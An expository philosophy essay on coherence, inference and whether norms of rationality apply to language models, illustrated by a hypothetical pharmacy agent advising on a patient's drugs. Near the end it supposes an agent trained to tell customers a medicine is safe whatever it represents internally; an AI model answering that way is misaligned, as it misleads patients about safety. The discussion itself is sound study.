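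Christensen's reply doesn't make ordinary contradictions acceptable. If a set of claims cannot all be true, the agent should expect at least one error among them, so its doubts about the claims, measured as in Field's principle, must add up to at least 1. It therefore can't be more than 0.5 confident in both of two contradictory claims, or more than two thirds confident in all three of the claims about Ms Lee. With a hundred jointly inconsistent claims, it may be 0.99 confident in every one. An inspector who finds three confident answers that cannot all be true has therefore found a fault, but even a careful agent may give a thousand answers that prove inconsistent only when she puts them all together.

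The scoring of beliefs used above supports this. If the author believes her book's 1,000 claims, she can expect 990 true beliefs and 10 false ones, for a score of 970. Suspending judgement on all of them would score 0. So the argument against believing a flat contradiction gives her no reason to stop believing them.

The agent has to stop combining its beliefs without limit. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concludes that the rule of combining separate conclusions into one is unreliable under uncertainty. An agent may rely on each record when the question is about that patient, but it should not infer that the whole database is correct.

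The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Putting Logic in its Place* agrees with Christensen that the usual arguments for consistent belief support his probabilistic requirement just as well. But the reviewer also thinks that the argument from human fallibility generalizes and undercuts Christensen's own view. One could argue, for example, that a modest reasoner should also expect some incoherence among her many credences. This version seems weaker than the original paradox, because the author's admission makes her beliefs inconsistent, whereas suspecting that one's credences don't fit together somewhere doesn't by itself make them incoherent.

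### Which belief should change?

The best of the principles linking logic to belief left the agent free to give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. Broome builds the same freedom into his account of rationality by giving its requirements wide scope, so that the word "requires" governs a whole combination of beliefs. The difference is easiest to see in two versions of closure:

- Narrow scope: if the agent believes p and believes that p implies q, then rationality requires it to believe q.
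- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if the agent believes p and believes that p implies q, it believes q.

Worsnip (2015) explains in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers* that an agent can satisfy a wide-scope requirement either by making the if-clause false, as the agent with Ms Lee's letter did, or by making the then-clause true.

The choice between the two readings matters most for beliefs about evidence. Suppose Darren believes his evidence supports the claim that the Earth is flat. Many philosophers hold that rationality requires people to believe what they think their evidence supports. On the narrow reading, rationality therefore requires Darren to believe that the Earth is flat. If we also have reason to do what rationality requires, Darren has acquired a reason to believe it simply by misjudging his evidence. On the wide reading this doesn't follow, because he can comply by dropping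 his belief about the evidence.

Defenders of narrow scope, including the philosopher Niko Kolodny, object that the wide reading treats two different changes as equally good. Suppose the pharmacy agent judges that its reference works show A and B to be dangerous together, but doesn't yet believe that they are. It can restore coherence by forming that belief, or by dropping its judgement about the reference works merely because it lacks the belief. The second change looks like ignoring evidence. Broome's allies answer that separate rules govern which attitudes one may base on which, and that these rules forbid the second change. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, draws on both views, holding that moving from incoherence to coherence is always structurally rational, but that in some cases it also matters how the reasoner gets there. A tester who sees only the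 agent's final answers can check whether they cohere, but not which of these changes produced them.

### Why care about coherence?

Kolodny also raised a more basic challenge in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). Suppose the agent believes both that Ms Lee may take B and that she may not. The evidence can't adequately support both beliefs, so an agent that follows its evidence will give up at least one of them. A separate requirement of coherence then seems unnecessary. Kolodny thinks that reasoners should attend to their evidence and that coherence should play no part in their deliberation. Someone who cared about coherence for its own sake might even give up the true belief and keep the false one.

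Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, asks whether the fact that rationality requires something is a reason to do it. He believes that we ought to be coherent, but finds no satisfactory argument that rationality's requirements give us reasons. One suggestion in the literature is that coherence helps others to interpret us. This has some appeal for a pharmacist who gets both a yes and a no from the same agent and can't tell what to do. But it is hard to show that coherence always helps in this way, or that there is always a reason to want the help. Southwood, in *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, argues that it is a mistake to demand such an independent justification, comparable to asking why one should be moral and expecting an answer from outside morality.

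Following the evidence also does not always seem to guarantee coherence, because evidence is often too rough to fix a single credence. Suppose it permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 that Ms Lee has a kidney condition, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 that she doesn't. An agent with credences of 0.61 and 0.40 stays within the evidence on both questions, but its credences add up to 1.01 instead of 1. Someone who sides with Kolodny can reply that evidence never permits more than one credence, or that rough evidence calls for a range of credences instead of a precise figure. Unless one of these replies succeeds, coherence is a further requirement beyond following the evidence.

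Alex Worsnip, who treats structural and substantive rationality as two independent kinds, gives coherence a different role. As Daoust (2023) describes his view, we should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate. When the agent reviews Ms Lee's case, it can consider that she is on A and may not take B, or that she has stopped A and may take B. It does not consider believing all at once that she is on A, that nobody on A may take B, and that she may take B. It then uses the evidence to choose among the remaining combinations. Coherence is never itself a reason to weigh against evidence such as a doctor's letter, so Worsnip can agree with Kolodny that it would be odd to believe something because it made one's beliefs more coherent.

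Worsnip also rejects the demand for one general reason to be coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023), in *Notes to Structural Rationality*, point out that some reason or other against each incoherent combination would be enough.

Kolodny could still ask why incoherent combinations are off-limits. If the reason is that evidence can never support all their members, he would seem to have been right. Rosa's *Coherence and Knowability* proposes instead that the members of an incoherent combination cannot all be knowledge. Rosa thinks this also explains what is wrong with certain conflicts between a person's beliefs and her view of what she ought to believe, where it is less clear that the evidence could never support both.

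This dispute matters much less to somebody assessing an agent from outside. Even if Kolodny is right that the agent itself should think only about its evidence, a pharmacist who knows nothing else about the drug has a reason to check when the agent's answers are inconsistent.

### Does agreement make the answers true?

Consistent answers may all be false, but answers that support one another may seem to deserve more confidence. Coherence in this sense requires mutual support as well as consistency. Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue in *Coherence and Incoherence* that most recent theories overlook the difference between attitudes that support each other and attitudes that are unrelated. For example, a belief about Ms Lee's kidneys is consistent with a belief about the price of umbrellas, but neither supports the other.

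Mutual support matters a great deal in ordinary inquiry. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) begins with an inquirer who has several sources, none very trustworthy, and little to go on except how well their reports agree. *Coherentists*, who hold that beliefs can be justified by supporting one another, often appeal to such cases. According to *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, they claim that two witnesses who agree without conferring can justify belief in their story even if neither would be credible alone.

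A calculation helps to show what is right and wrong in this claim. Suppose the pharmacist starts with a credence of 0.1 that Ms Lee has stopped taking drug A. Ms Lee's husband and her physiotherapist each say that she has. Each is twice as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, and they have not spoken to each other. The first report raises the pharmacist's credence to about 0.18, and the second raises it to about 0.31. A third similar, independent report would raise it to about 0.47. Several agreeing reports can therefore make a claim credible even when no single report would.

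But each report had to be some evidence on its own. If the husband and the physiotherapist were both guessing, they would be just as likely to say that she had stopped if she had not, and the probability would stay at 0.1 however many such people agreed. If the physiotherapist were only repeating what the husband told her, the probability would stay at 0.18.

Bovens and Hartmann prove in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no ranking of sets of reports by coherence guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even holding fixed the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the claims are true. They assume that the sources are independent and partially reliable, that sets may be of any size, and that a set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of its claims.

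An invented case shows how such a ranking can fail. Two sets of three claims, S and T, each have a prior probability of 0.1 that all three claims are true. In S, the probability is 0.3 that exactly one claim is false and 0.6 that all three are false. In T, it is 0.1 that exactly one is false and 0.8 that exactly two are. Three independent sources then report the claims in each set, one claim per source. If a source is twice as likely to report a claim when it is true, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.31 that everything in S is true, against 0.29 for T. If a source is ten times as likely to do so, the probabilities are 0.77 for S and 0.85 for T. Which set is more credible depends on the quality of the sources, even though the claims fit together in the same way in both cases. Any fixed ranking of S and T by coherence will therefore be wrong for one kind of source.

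Olsson later proved a similar result in a different way, also for independent sources that are individually credible. He took it to refute the coherence theory of justification, while Bovens and Hartmann drew a milder conclusion. Some critics object that independent witnesses are a special case and that coherence may do better under other conditions, which the results don't rule out. Agreement also still has value in cases like that of the husband and the physiotherapist, where one can say how reliable the sources are and calculate the probability directly.

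These assumptions affect what a pharmacist can learn by questioning a single agent. If she asks about Ms Lee in ten different ways and gets the same answer each time, she has some evidence that the answer does not depend on her wording. But the ten answers are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same model and the same records. If the entry about drug A is out of date, all ten may be wrong, and she could learn more by calling the hospital than by asking another ten questions.

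## How does drawing a conclusion make a reasoner responsible for it?

A pharmacist may find that all of an agent's answers fit together and still not know how it reached any of them. When people assess one another, they care about how a conclusion was reached. A student who argues invalidly for a true conclusion loses marks for the argument. The philosopher Paul Boghossian thinks such criticism makes sense only if inferring is something the reasoner does, and he bases his account of inference on this idea. His critics agree that an inference is more than one thought causing another, but they disagree about what else it requires and whether it makes the reasoner responsible for the conclusion.

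### Inference and association

Boghossian (2012) starts *What is inference?* with an everyday example. He wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. He regards this inference as conscious and voluntary, even though it is quick and nearly automatic.

Whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he might go on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) uses elimination to look for what inference requires beyond causation.

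Causation can't be the difference, because it is present in both cases. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith proposed that a transition is reasoning when mental representations interact because of their content, but the depressive's thoughts do this too, since the thought of fun in particular brings on the thought of suffering. Support for the conclusion can't be the difference either. Rain supports the conclusion about the streets, and one man's fun doesn't support anything about the world's suffering, but people often infer from premises that don't support their conclusions. We can call these transitions bad only because they are inferences, since the same transitions would be unobjectionable as mere associations.

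The remaining difference is how the thinker regards the premise. Boghossian takes the rain to be evidence of wet streets, but the depressive doesn't take his own fun to be evidence of suffering. Under the taking condition, to infer is to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. The second requirement excludes the agent that refuses Ms Lee based on file order, even if that agent also registers that her record rules out drug B.

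The case of the depressive is weaker evidence for the taking condition than it looks. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, points out that a depressive probably already believes that the world is full of suffering, and that his fun merely brings this belief to mind. If so, he infers nothing because the first judgement isn't the basis of the second, and we don't need taking to explain this. Smithies also shows that taking doesn't exclude association. Suppose the man does wrongly take his fun to support the claim about suffering, and the two thoughts together cause him, by some quirk of association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. They might cause the belief about suffering by the same quirk, and neither belief would be inferred. Whether the taking condition excludes such cases depends on what it means by "because", which Boghossian leaves unanalysed. His condition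 may still be necessary for inference, but it does not by itself separate inference from association.

### The argument from responsibility

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) draws his main reason for the condition from three features that make inference matter to the theory of knowledge. Inference makes the premises the reasoner's basis for the conclusion, it thereby makes the belief rest on good or bad reasons, and it makes the reasoner responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Responsibility is a separate feature because a process such as digestion, which people control only indirectly, can go well or badly without anyone being responsible for it.

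The argument then has five steps.

1. We hold people responsible for how well they reason, and we count it when we judge how rational they are.
2. We do not hold them responsible in this way for what merely happens in their minds.
3. So inferring is something the thinker does, has control over, and could have done differently.
4. A thinker who draws a conclusion because she takes her premises to support it is doing something, and no other explanation of how inferring could be an action seems to be available.
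5. So inferring involves taking.

The second step relies on two kinds of example, the stray thoughts that other thoughts prompt in us and the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, psychologists have described vision as working by unconscious inference. Boghossian doesn't object to the word "inference", but he insists that nobody is irrational because the lines look unequal to her. If she knows about the illusion and still believes that the lines are unequal, she is at fault for that belief, but she is still not responsible for the visual processing that makes them look unequal.

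The philosopher Mark Richard accepts that people are responsible for their reasoning but denies that they have to perform it. A vice-president for quality control is responsible for products that she did not assemble. Similarly, when a lamp won't light, it may simply occur to someone that he pulled a wire loose while changing the bulb. He did not carry out the process that produced this belief, but he can check the belief and keep or reject it. Boghossian replies that this makes him responsible for the belief, not for the reasoning. He would be just as responsible for a belief that popped into his head by association. He also has to reason to check the belief, so Richard's account still needs the kind of reasoning that Richard hoped to do without.

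Richard also mentions implicit bias, where we seem to blame people for mechanisms they don't control. Boghossian answers with the example of a man who doesn't know he is colour-blind. The man's judgements about colour are faulty, but he isn't irrational. Once he finds out, he has to allow for the defect. This is a good answer, but it also supports Richard's view a little, because the man is now responsible for monitoring a process that he still doesn't perform. We could be responsible for much of our quick, everyday reasoning in the same supervisory way.

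The fourth step is the weakest. Boghossian claims only that taking is one clear way for reasoning to be an action. In his view, an action needs an aim and some idea of how to achieve it, and taking supplies that idea. McHugh and Way (2016) object in *Against the Taking Condition* that working out how to achieve an aim is itself reasoning. If all reasoning required an idea of how to achieve its aim, every piece of reasoning would need an earlier piece, and nobody could begin.

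Smithies argues that the argument proves too much, because we also hold people responsible for their perceptual beliefs. A pharmacist who reads "10 mg" on a clear label and, for no reason, believes that the tablets contain 50 mg can be blamed for that belief. Yet Boghossian accepts that perceptual belief involves no taking. When it looks to you as if Paul is in the room, your experience already presents him as being there, and you only have to accept what it presents. That may explain why perceptual beliefs need no taking to be justified, but we are still responsible for them. So it is hard to see why responsibility should require taking in inference.

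### "Therefore", and Fermat's Last Theorem

Boghossian has other evidence for the taking condition. Suppose somebody says, "My horoscope promised great things, therefore I will pass the test, but that is a bad inference." She seems to contradict herself. Ulf Hlobil, who described the puzzle, asked how this could be, since an inference is an act, and an act has no content for a judgement to contradict. On Boghossian's account, she took the horoscope to support her conclusion when she drew it, and by calling the inference bad she denies that it does.

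McHugh and Way reply that it is just as strange to say "It will rain, but I have no reason to think so". We can't explain this by supposing that every belief comes with a second belief that one has a reason for the first, because the second would then need a third, and so on for ever. Some combinations of attitudes must therefore be irrational without containing a hidden contradiction, and inferring a conclusion while rejecting the inference may be one of them.

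Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no two positive whole cubes add up to another whole cube, and likewise for every higher power. Suppose, as Boghossian does, that it follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Somebody who knows the axioms but not Andrew Wiles's proof can't simply infer the theorem from them, even if she doesn't mind being irrational. Boghossian thinks this is because she doesn't see that the axioms support the theorem, so she can't take them to support it. He makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, to whom much more was obvious. One could build a creature that passed straight from the axioms to the theorem, since one can wire in any transition, but it would not be inferring, because it would not make the step as a result of approving it.

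If inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, that would explain why someone can't infer a theorem from axioms she can't take to support it. But McHugh and Way ask why she can't take the axioms to support the theorem, and they suggest that there are limits to how irrational a person can be. Those limits could equally explain why she can't make the inference, without any appeal to taking. Boghossian also observes that "so" or "therefore" always fits before a conclusion, but McHugh and Way reply that the word may merely mark that the speaker is inferring. He thinks that taking also explains the difference between inferences meant to be conclusive and those meant to establish a probability. They reply that people often reason without any view about which kind of inference they are making.

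These replies remove much of the support for the taking condition, but defenders of any rival account still have to explain why the wired-up creature isn't inferring, or accept that it is.

### Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the logician and author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to also accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees and adds this to the premises, but still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without getting the Tortoise to accept it.

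The taking condition seems to put every reasoner in this position. Suppose the pharmacy agent accepts its two premises about Ms Lee. To infer that she must not take drug B, it must take them to support that conclusion. If taking is a further belief, the agent now has three beliefs and still has to get from them to the conclusion. If that step is also an inference, it requires a fourth belief, that the first three support the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end, so the agent never reaches the conclusion and never refuses the drug.

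A similar problem arises over how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she has to infer that they do, she must also take the premises of that earlier inference to support its conclusion, which would require a still earlier inference, and so on.

Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved, but he now has an answer to each. He says the taking is not an ordinary belief and, in basic cases, comes from an intuition, an immediate impression that the conclusion follows, which does not have to be inferred. To explain how the taking leads to the conclusion, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides the player's strokes without his inferring anything during the rally.

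Smithies doubts both answers. The player hits a backhand because he believes that the ball is coming to his left. This belief and his standing intention together produce a new intention, to hit a backhand now. This process has the form of an inference, even if it is fast and unconscious. Intuitions may need no justification because they are conscious appearances, like the way a thing looks. But Boghossian admits that quick inferences, such as the one about wet streets, involve no such conscious state. He holds that the taking is then tacit, like the rules for unlocking a phone, which people first learn explicitly and later follow without thinking about them. Such a tacit state looks like a standing belief, and beliefs need justification, so the regress returns.

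Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. The thinker registers either that all steps of a certain kind are in order or that this particular step is. If she registers the general claim, she needs another inference to apply it to the present case. If she registers the specific one, we have to explain how she arrives at it. Since she can make any number of new inferences of the same kind, it seems that she must derive each specific claim from something general, which takes another inference. The only way to avoid this is to allow that some states guide thought without the thinker having to work out what they imply. But then, at some point, she moves properly from one state to another without taking the move to be in order, and Wright asks why inference could not be such a move.

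This argument is persuasive. It leaves little reason to think that people must take their premises to support their conclusions whenever they infer, although they sometimes do, as when they check each line of a proof.

### Inference without taking

Wright calls his replacement the Simple Proposal. A thinker infers a conclusion from some premises when she accepts the premises and moves to accepting the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them. He compares inferring to the action of a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. Her belief and desire fully explain her trip, without our adding that she thought about whether they were good reasons for it. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

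Inference thus remains an action, as Boghossian wanted for the sake of responsibility. But Wright thinks that broadly conforming to basic rules of logic such as modus ponens is part of having beliefs at all, and that thinkers do not follow these rules as they might follow a recipe. Similarly, if somebody never acted on her supposed desires, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them. Wright sees a difficulty in the fact that some people regularly reason that if it rained, the streets are wet, that it did not rain, and that the streets are therefore dry. They are surely inferring, but conforming to this invalid pattern can't be part of having beliefs. Wright's proposal also depends entirely on the notion of acting for one reason and not another, and he has no account of what that is.

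McHugh and Way keep two weaker claims from Boghossian. The first is that someone who infers treats her premises as supporting her conclusion. She uses them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did, though she need not have any thought about support. The second is that she is committed to their supporting it, because her inference is defensible only if they do, and because she would be irrational to make it while doubting that they did. These claims preserve much of what we want from responsibility. If a patient's daughter shows that the premises don't support the conclusion, her objection is relevant even if the reasoner never considered whether they did.

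Smithies goes further and argues that a reasoner can infer without being responsible for its inferences at all. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and the family dog fetches a ball to play. Both know who is at the door, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference. But nobody blames a toddler or a dog for reasoning badly. Boghossian excludes animals from inference, partly because he doubts that they could have done otherwise, though he includes children, whom we do tell not to jump to conclusions. Smithies replies that we don't blame toddlers and animals for their actions either, and nobody concludes from this that they never act for reasons. He thinks they aren't responsible because they lack the capacity to reflect, that is, to consider their reasons and regulate their beliefs and actions accordingly.

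This division seems right because it explains why we begin to criticize children's reasoning at about the time they can use the criticism, without implying that they didn't reason before then.

### Not knowing what one is responding to

Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* describes people who can't find out why they drew a conclusion, though Boghossian's picture implies that a reasoner always can. In one case, you are waiting in line at a post office, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but you could not say so, and you know of no general rule linking these things to kindness. In another case, you lose your appetite for pepperoni pizza after one slice and conclude that it is horrible. You don't realize that you are responding to the salt and grease, to arguments against eating meat whose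 force you have begun to feel, and to having recently learned that somebody you dislike loves pepperoni.

Siegel counts both as inferences because the quality of each conclusion depends on the quality of what went into it. An enemy's taste in food is a poor reason to reject a pizza, so a conclusion that rests on it is worse. In her view, inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, and we assess that response. Association differs because it responds to a concept and not to a claim. If dusk reminds you to buy lightbulbs because you link "dark" with "light", your beliefs about the dark make no difference. She gives a series of such contrasts but no definition of the inferential response, so her account is better at sorting examples than at explaining them.

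It also leads to a different view of criticism. For Siegel, an inference reflects well or badly on the thinker's rationality even if she can't identify her grounds. But Boghossian's colour-blind man escapes criticism because he doesn't know about his defect. These views are compatible if we distinguish judging the reasoning from blaming the reasoner. We can say you reasoned badly about the pizza but hesitate to blame you until somebody has pointed out what you were responding to.

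### Rules, contents and resemblances

Other philosophers start with psychology and address responsibility later. Kornblith compares two animals, in passages that Boghossian quotes. A frog will keep flicking its tongue at metal pellets rolled past it, as if each were a fly. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's mental process as reasoning because it combines new information with old. Boghossian allows that "inference" in animals, visual systems and machines may be nothing more than transitions sensitive to content. But he denies that anyone is responsible for inference of this kind, and the example of the depressive shows that the criterion counts too much as reasoning in people.

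Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, set a stricter condition. A transition between thoughts is an inference when a rule built into the mind's architecture produces it and that rule concerns only the thoughts' logical structure. A rule is built in if a thought that fits its first part always leads to a thought that fits its second, unless something such as a memory limit or a brain injury interferes. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so it never becomes an extra premise and Carroll's regress can't start. On their account, the creature wired to pass from the axioms to Fermat's theorem isn't inferring, because its rule is tied to one subject matter.

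They also propose a practical test, which is that evidence changes inferences but not associations. If you learn that bananas are red and that pranksters have been fooling you, you will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An association weakens only when you encounter the two things separately often enough, so explaining to the depressive that his evening out has no bearing on the world's suffering would not weaken his association between them.

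They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues which suggests that the rules can work without awareness. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that nobody would notice it. This made q easier to process, but flashing "q" instead did not make p easier to process. A mere association between p and q would probably work in both directions. The result is good evidence of fast, unconscious sensitivity to logical form, though making a thought easier to process is less than making somebody believe it.

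Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people decide what to think about and for how long, but that the step from premises to conclusion is not an intentional act. They don't address when an inference justifies its conclusion. They describe a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step by thinking "p, therefore q". A logician who rejects modus ponens may find that she still reasons by it, in which case she infers without endorsing the step. If a reasoner must stand behind her inferences to be responsible for them, this disposition may be how she does so.

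Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treats inference as refined similarity judgement that needs no logical rules at the basic level. A pharmacist might withhold a drug because a patient's symptoms resemble those of earlier patients who reacted badly to it. She has no rule in mind, but she has learned from experience which resemblances matter. This refinement is important because judging by crude resemblance is hardly different from association. On this view, a reasoner would be easiest to hold responsible if it could notice that a comparison had misled it and compare differently next time.

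### What each account requires of a machine

None of these conditions is stated in terms of neurons or consciousness, though the intuitions Boghossian appeals to are conscious states. We can therefore ask whether a system meets them as long as it has something like beliefs, but it is disputed whether language models have anything like beliefs.

| Account | To infer, a system must | To be responsible for the inference, it must |
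|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | take its premises to support the conclusion, and draw it because of that | do the same, with control over whether it draws the conclusion |
| Wright | accept the conclusion for the reason that it accepts the premises | Left open, though inferring already counts as an action |
| McHugh and Way | treat the premises as supporting the conclusion | Left open, though its step is defensible only if they do support it |
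| Smithies | base the conclusion on the premises, with no need to represent their support | be able to reflect on its reasons and correct itself |
| Siegel | respond to information so that the conclusion is only as well founded as that information | do nothing more for its reasoning to count for or against it |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | have built-in rules that respond to the logical structure of its thoughts | Left open |
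| Kornblith | have representations that interact because of their content | Left open |
| Buckner | judge by resemblances that it has learned to weigh | Left open |

If the pharmacy agent refuses Ms Lee drug B but would have cleared her had either premise been missing, that is some evidence that it meets Kornblith's condition. To meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, it would have to do equally well with invented drugs, or with claims unrelated to medicine. Boghossian's condition would also require an engineer to find something in the agent that amounts to its taking the record to rule out B, and to show that the refusal depends on it. Printing "therefore" would not be enough on any of these accounts, since the agent could print it after refusing whoever was first in the queue.

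The accounts disagree most about an agent that passes every test of this kind but can't use an objection to reassess its conclusion. If a pharmacist shows it that Ms Lee's record doesn't support the refusal, it either repeats the refusal or withdraws it at random. Smithies could say that the agent infers, as a toddler does, but isn't responsible for its conclusion, while Boghossian would say that it doesn't infer at all.

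Boghossian rules out machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at most the people who design, build or use them. This is a fair description of current practice, but it can't settle whether a machine could be responsible, because that practice might be mistaken or might change as machines do. A better test is to apply his own condition and check whether the machine draws its conclusions because it takes its premises to support them, and whether it could have refrained from drawing them.

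## Do norms of rationality apply to AI systems at all?

When we ask whether a machine draws a conclusion because it takes the premises to support that conclusion, we assume that it accepts the premises. If it accepts nothing, it can't reason badly. Suppose the pharmacy agent clears Ms Lee for drug B although its records rule that out. If the agent is arational, like a toaster, this is a malfunction, and anyone who calls the agent irrational has misunderstood what kind of thing it is. Counting the agent's contradictions won't show whether it is irrational or only malfunctioning, because a faulty scale can also give conflicting readings. We first need to know whether the agent has any states that the norms govern.

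### Can a language model have beliefs?

Hofweber and colleagues think one argument that language models have beliefs is too simple. The argument is that models seem to know facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that whoever knows something believes it. But a model might carry information for others to use without believing any of it, just as people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow although the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

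Even if some of a model's internal states represent the world, they are beliefs only if truth is their standard of correctness. The job of a pre-trained model, which has learned only to predict text, is to match the probabilities in its training text. Suppose that text contains a thousand claims that drug B is harmless, when B is dangerous. A state that makes the model continue "Drug B is" with "harmless" is then doing its job, so its falsehood is not a defect. The same is true even if the model has formed an internal picture of the world because such a picture helps with prediction. A simpler, false picture would do that job better if it predicted the text better.

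Chatbots are also trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that its answers score higher. If the raters reward truth, the training preserves some internal states because they contribute to true answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth thereby becomes the standard for these states, and that they may be beliefs. They think a model's states could also acquire this standard if a camera made them responsive to the model's surroundings, or if developers selected the training text for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

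Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière about whether a model's states represent the world at all. On that view, too, training on human preferences can make those states represent the world, but a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient.

One objection is that raters reward what they believe, which may be false. A rater who thinks B is harmless will mark down a correct warning about it. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection and leave it open, noting that philosophers have similar doubts about whether human perception reveals the truth or only appearances. The comparison helps, since a child whose parents wrongly correct her still has beliefs. A more troubling problem is that raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. A state that survives training because it leads to pleasing answers doesn't have truth as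 its standard, so a chatbot could have some states that are beliefs and others that only look like them.

The account also makes belief depend on a model's history. If one model acquired its weights through training on ratings for truth and another acquired the same weights by accident, only the first would have beliefs. Inspecting an agent's answers, or even its weights, therefore couldn't show whether it has beliefs.

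In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they have such dispositions but does not establish it. On this view, unstable answers count as evidence against a model having beliefs.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) urge caution about that inference in *Deflating Deflationism*. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", often because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. That is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People make mistakes on simple questions too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they often answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues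 conclude that because we ordinarily ascribe beliefs to chatbots, we have some reason to think chatbots have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason. This seems a fair starting point, provided that an unstable answer counts as evidence against the belief until somebody finds another explanation for the instability.

### Why a believer should be consistent

Even if a model has beliefs, it is not obvious why they should be consistent. Its training text is full of contradictions, and a model that captured the text perfectly would reproduce them. Hofweber and colleagues contrast this with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions. They argue that beliefs should be consistent because beliefs by their nature aim at truth, and at least one of two contradictory beliefs is false. Joyce's argument that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate also applies to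 models with this aim. On this view, a model that has only been pre-trained is arational, while a model further trained for truthfulness is subject to the norms of rationality and may break them.

Existing chatbots have been through both kinds of training, so when one contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or it may be accurately modelling inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers could separate these explanations by training new models on text whose consistency they control, since the usual training text is too large to check for contradictions. But they overstate the contrast with people. People also learn much of what they believe from others who contradict one another, and we still fault a pharmacist for giving inconsistent advice even if her textbooks disagreed.

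### Reading confidence from a "yes"

The laws of probability can govern a model's credences only if it has some. A language model computes many probabilities, but they belong to tokens, and a credence belongs to a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking the model whether the claim is true and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence in p = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

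Suppose the question is "Is it the case that Ms Lee may take drug B?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" a probability of 0.06. The remaining 0.40 goes to replies that do neither, such as advice to see a doctor. The credence is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9. Treating 0.54 as the credence would make the model look almost undecided, when the figure is low only because so much of the probability goes to replies that don't answer the question.

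The full measure adds up every way of assenting, including "yeah" and "indeed". Counting only "yes" and "no" gives an approximation. The full measure leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that she may", because they describe the model's own confidence and a tester will want to compare that description with the credence.

The definition allows credences to be incoherent. If the tester asks whether Ms Lee may *not* take B, and the same model gives "yes" and "no" 0.30 each, its credence in that claim is 0.5. The two credences then add up to 1.4 instead of 1. Allowing incoherence is a merit of the measure, because a definition that ruled it out could not be used to detect it.

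*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) takes a similar approach, adding up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and of "no". This was not possible for Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 or Mistral-Large, because their providers did not give access to the probabilities. For most of the other models, the values were close to 0 or 1. By the assent measure, those models were nearly certain of almost every answer, which is hard to believe given that they make mistakes.

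A deeper problem is that the measure captures what a model is disposed to say, which may differ from what it believes. An agent that a shop has trained to reassure customers might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 whenever someone asks whether a medicine is safe, whatever its internal states represent. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure fails for a model that can answer contrary to what it believes, and limit the measure to "revealed belief". This limit matters a great deal because ordinary chatbots, which are trained on helpfulness ratings, already have aims besides truth.

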